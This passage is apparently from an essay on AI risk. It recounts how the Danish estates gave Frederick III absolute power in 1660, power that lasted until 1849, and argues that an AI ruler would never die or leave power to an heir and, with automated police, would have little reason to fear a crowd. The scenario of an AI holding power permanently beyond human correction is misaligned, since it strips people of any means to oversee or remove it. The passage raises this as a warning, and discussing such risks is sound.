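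People have voluntarily handed over power before. In 1660 the Danish estates, an assembly of nobles, clergy and townsmen, made the crown hereditary and released King Frederick III from the charter that limited his powers. The clergy and townsmen wanted to break the nobles' privileges, and the nobles gave way while troops kept the gates of Copenhagen shut. Frederick soon became an absolute ruler, and Danes did not get a free constitution until 1849, after a new king inherited the throne and a crowd marched on his palace. An AI ruler would not die and leave its power to a more accommodating heir, and with automated police it would have less reason to fear a crowd.
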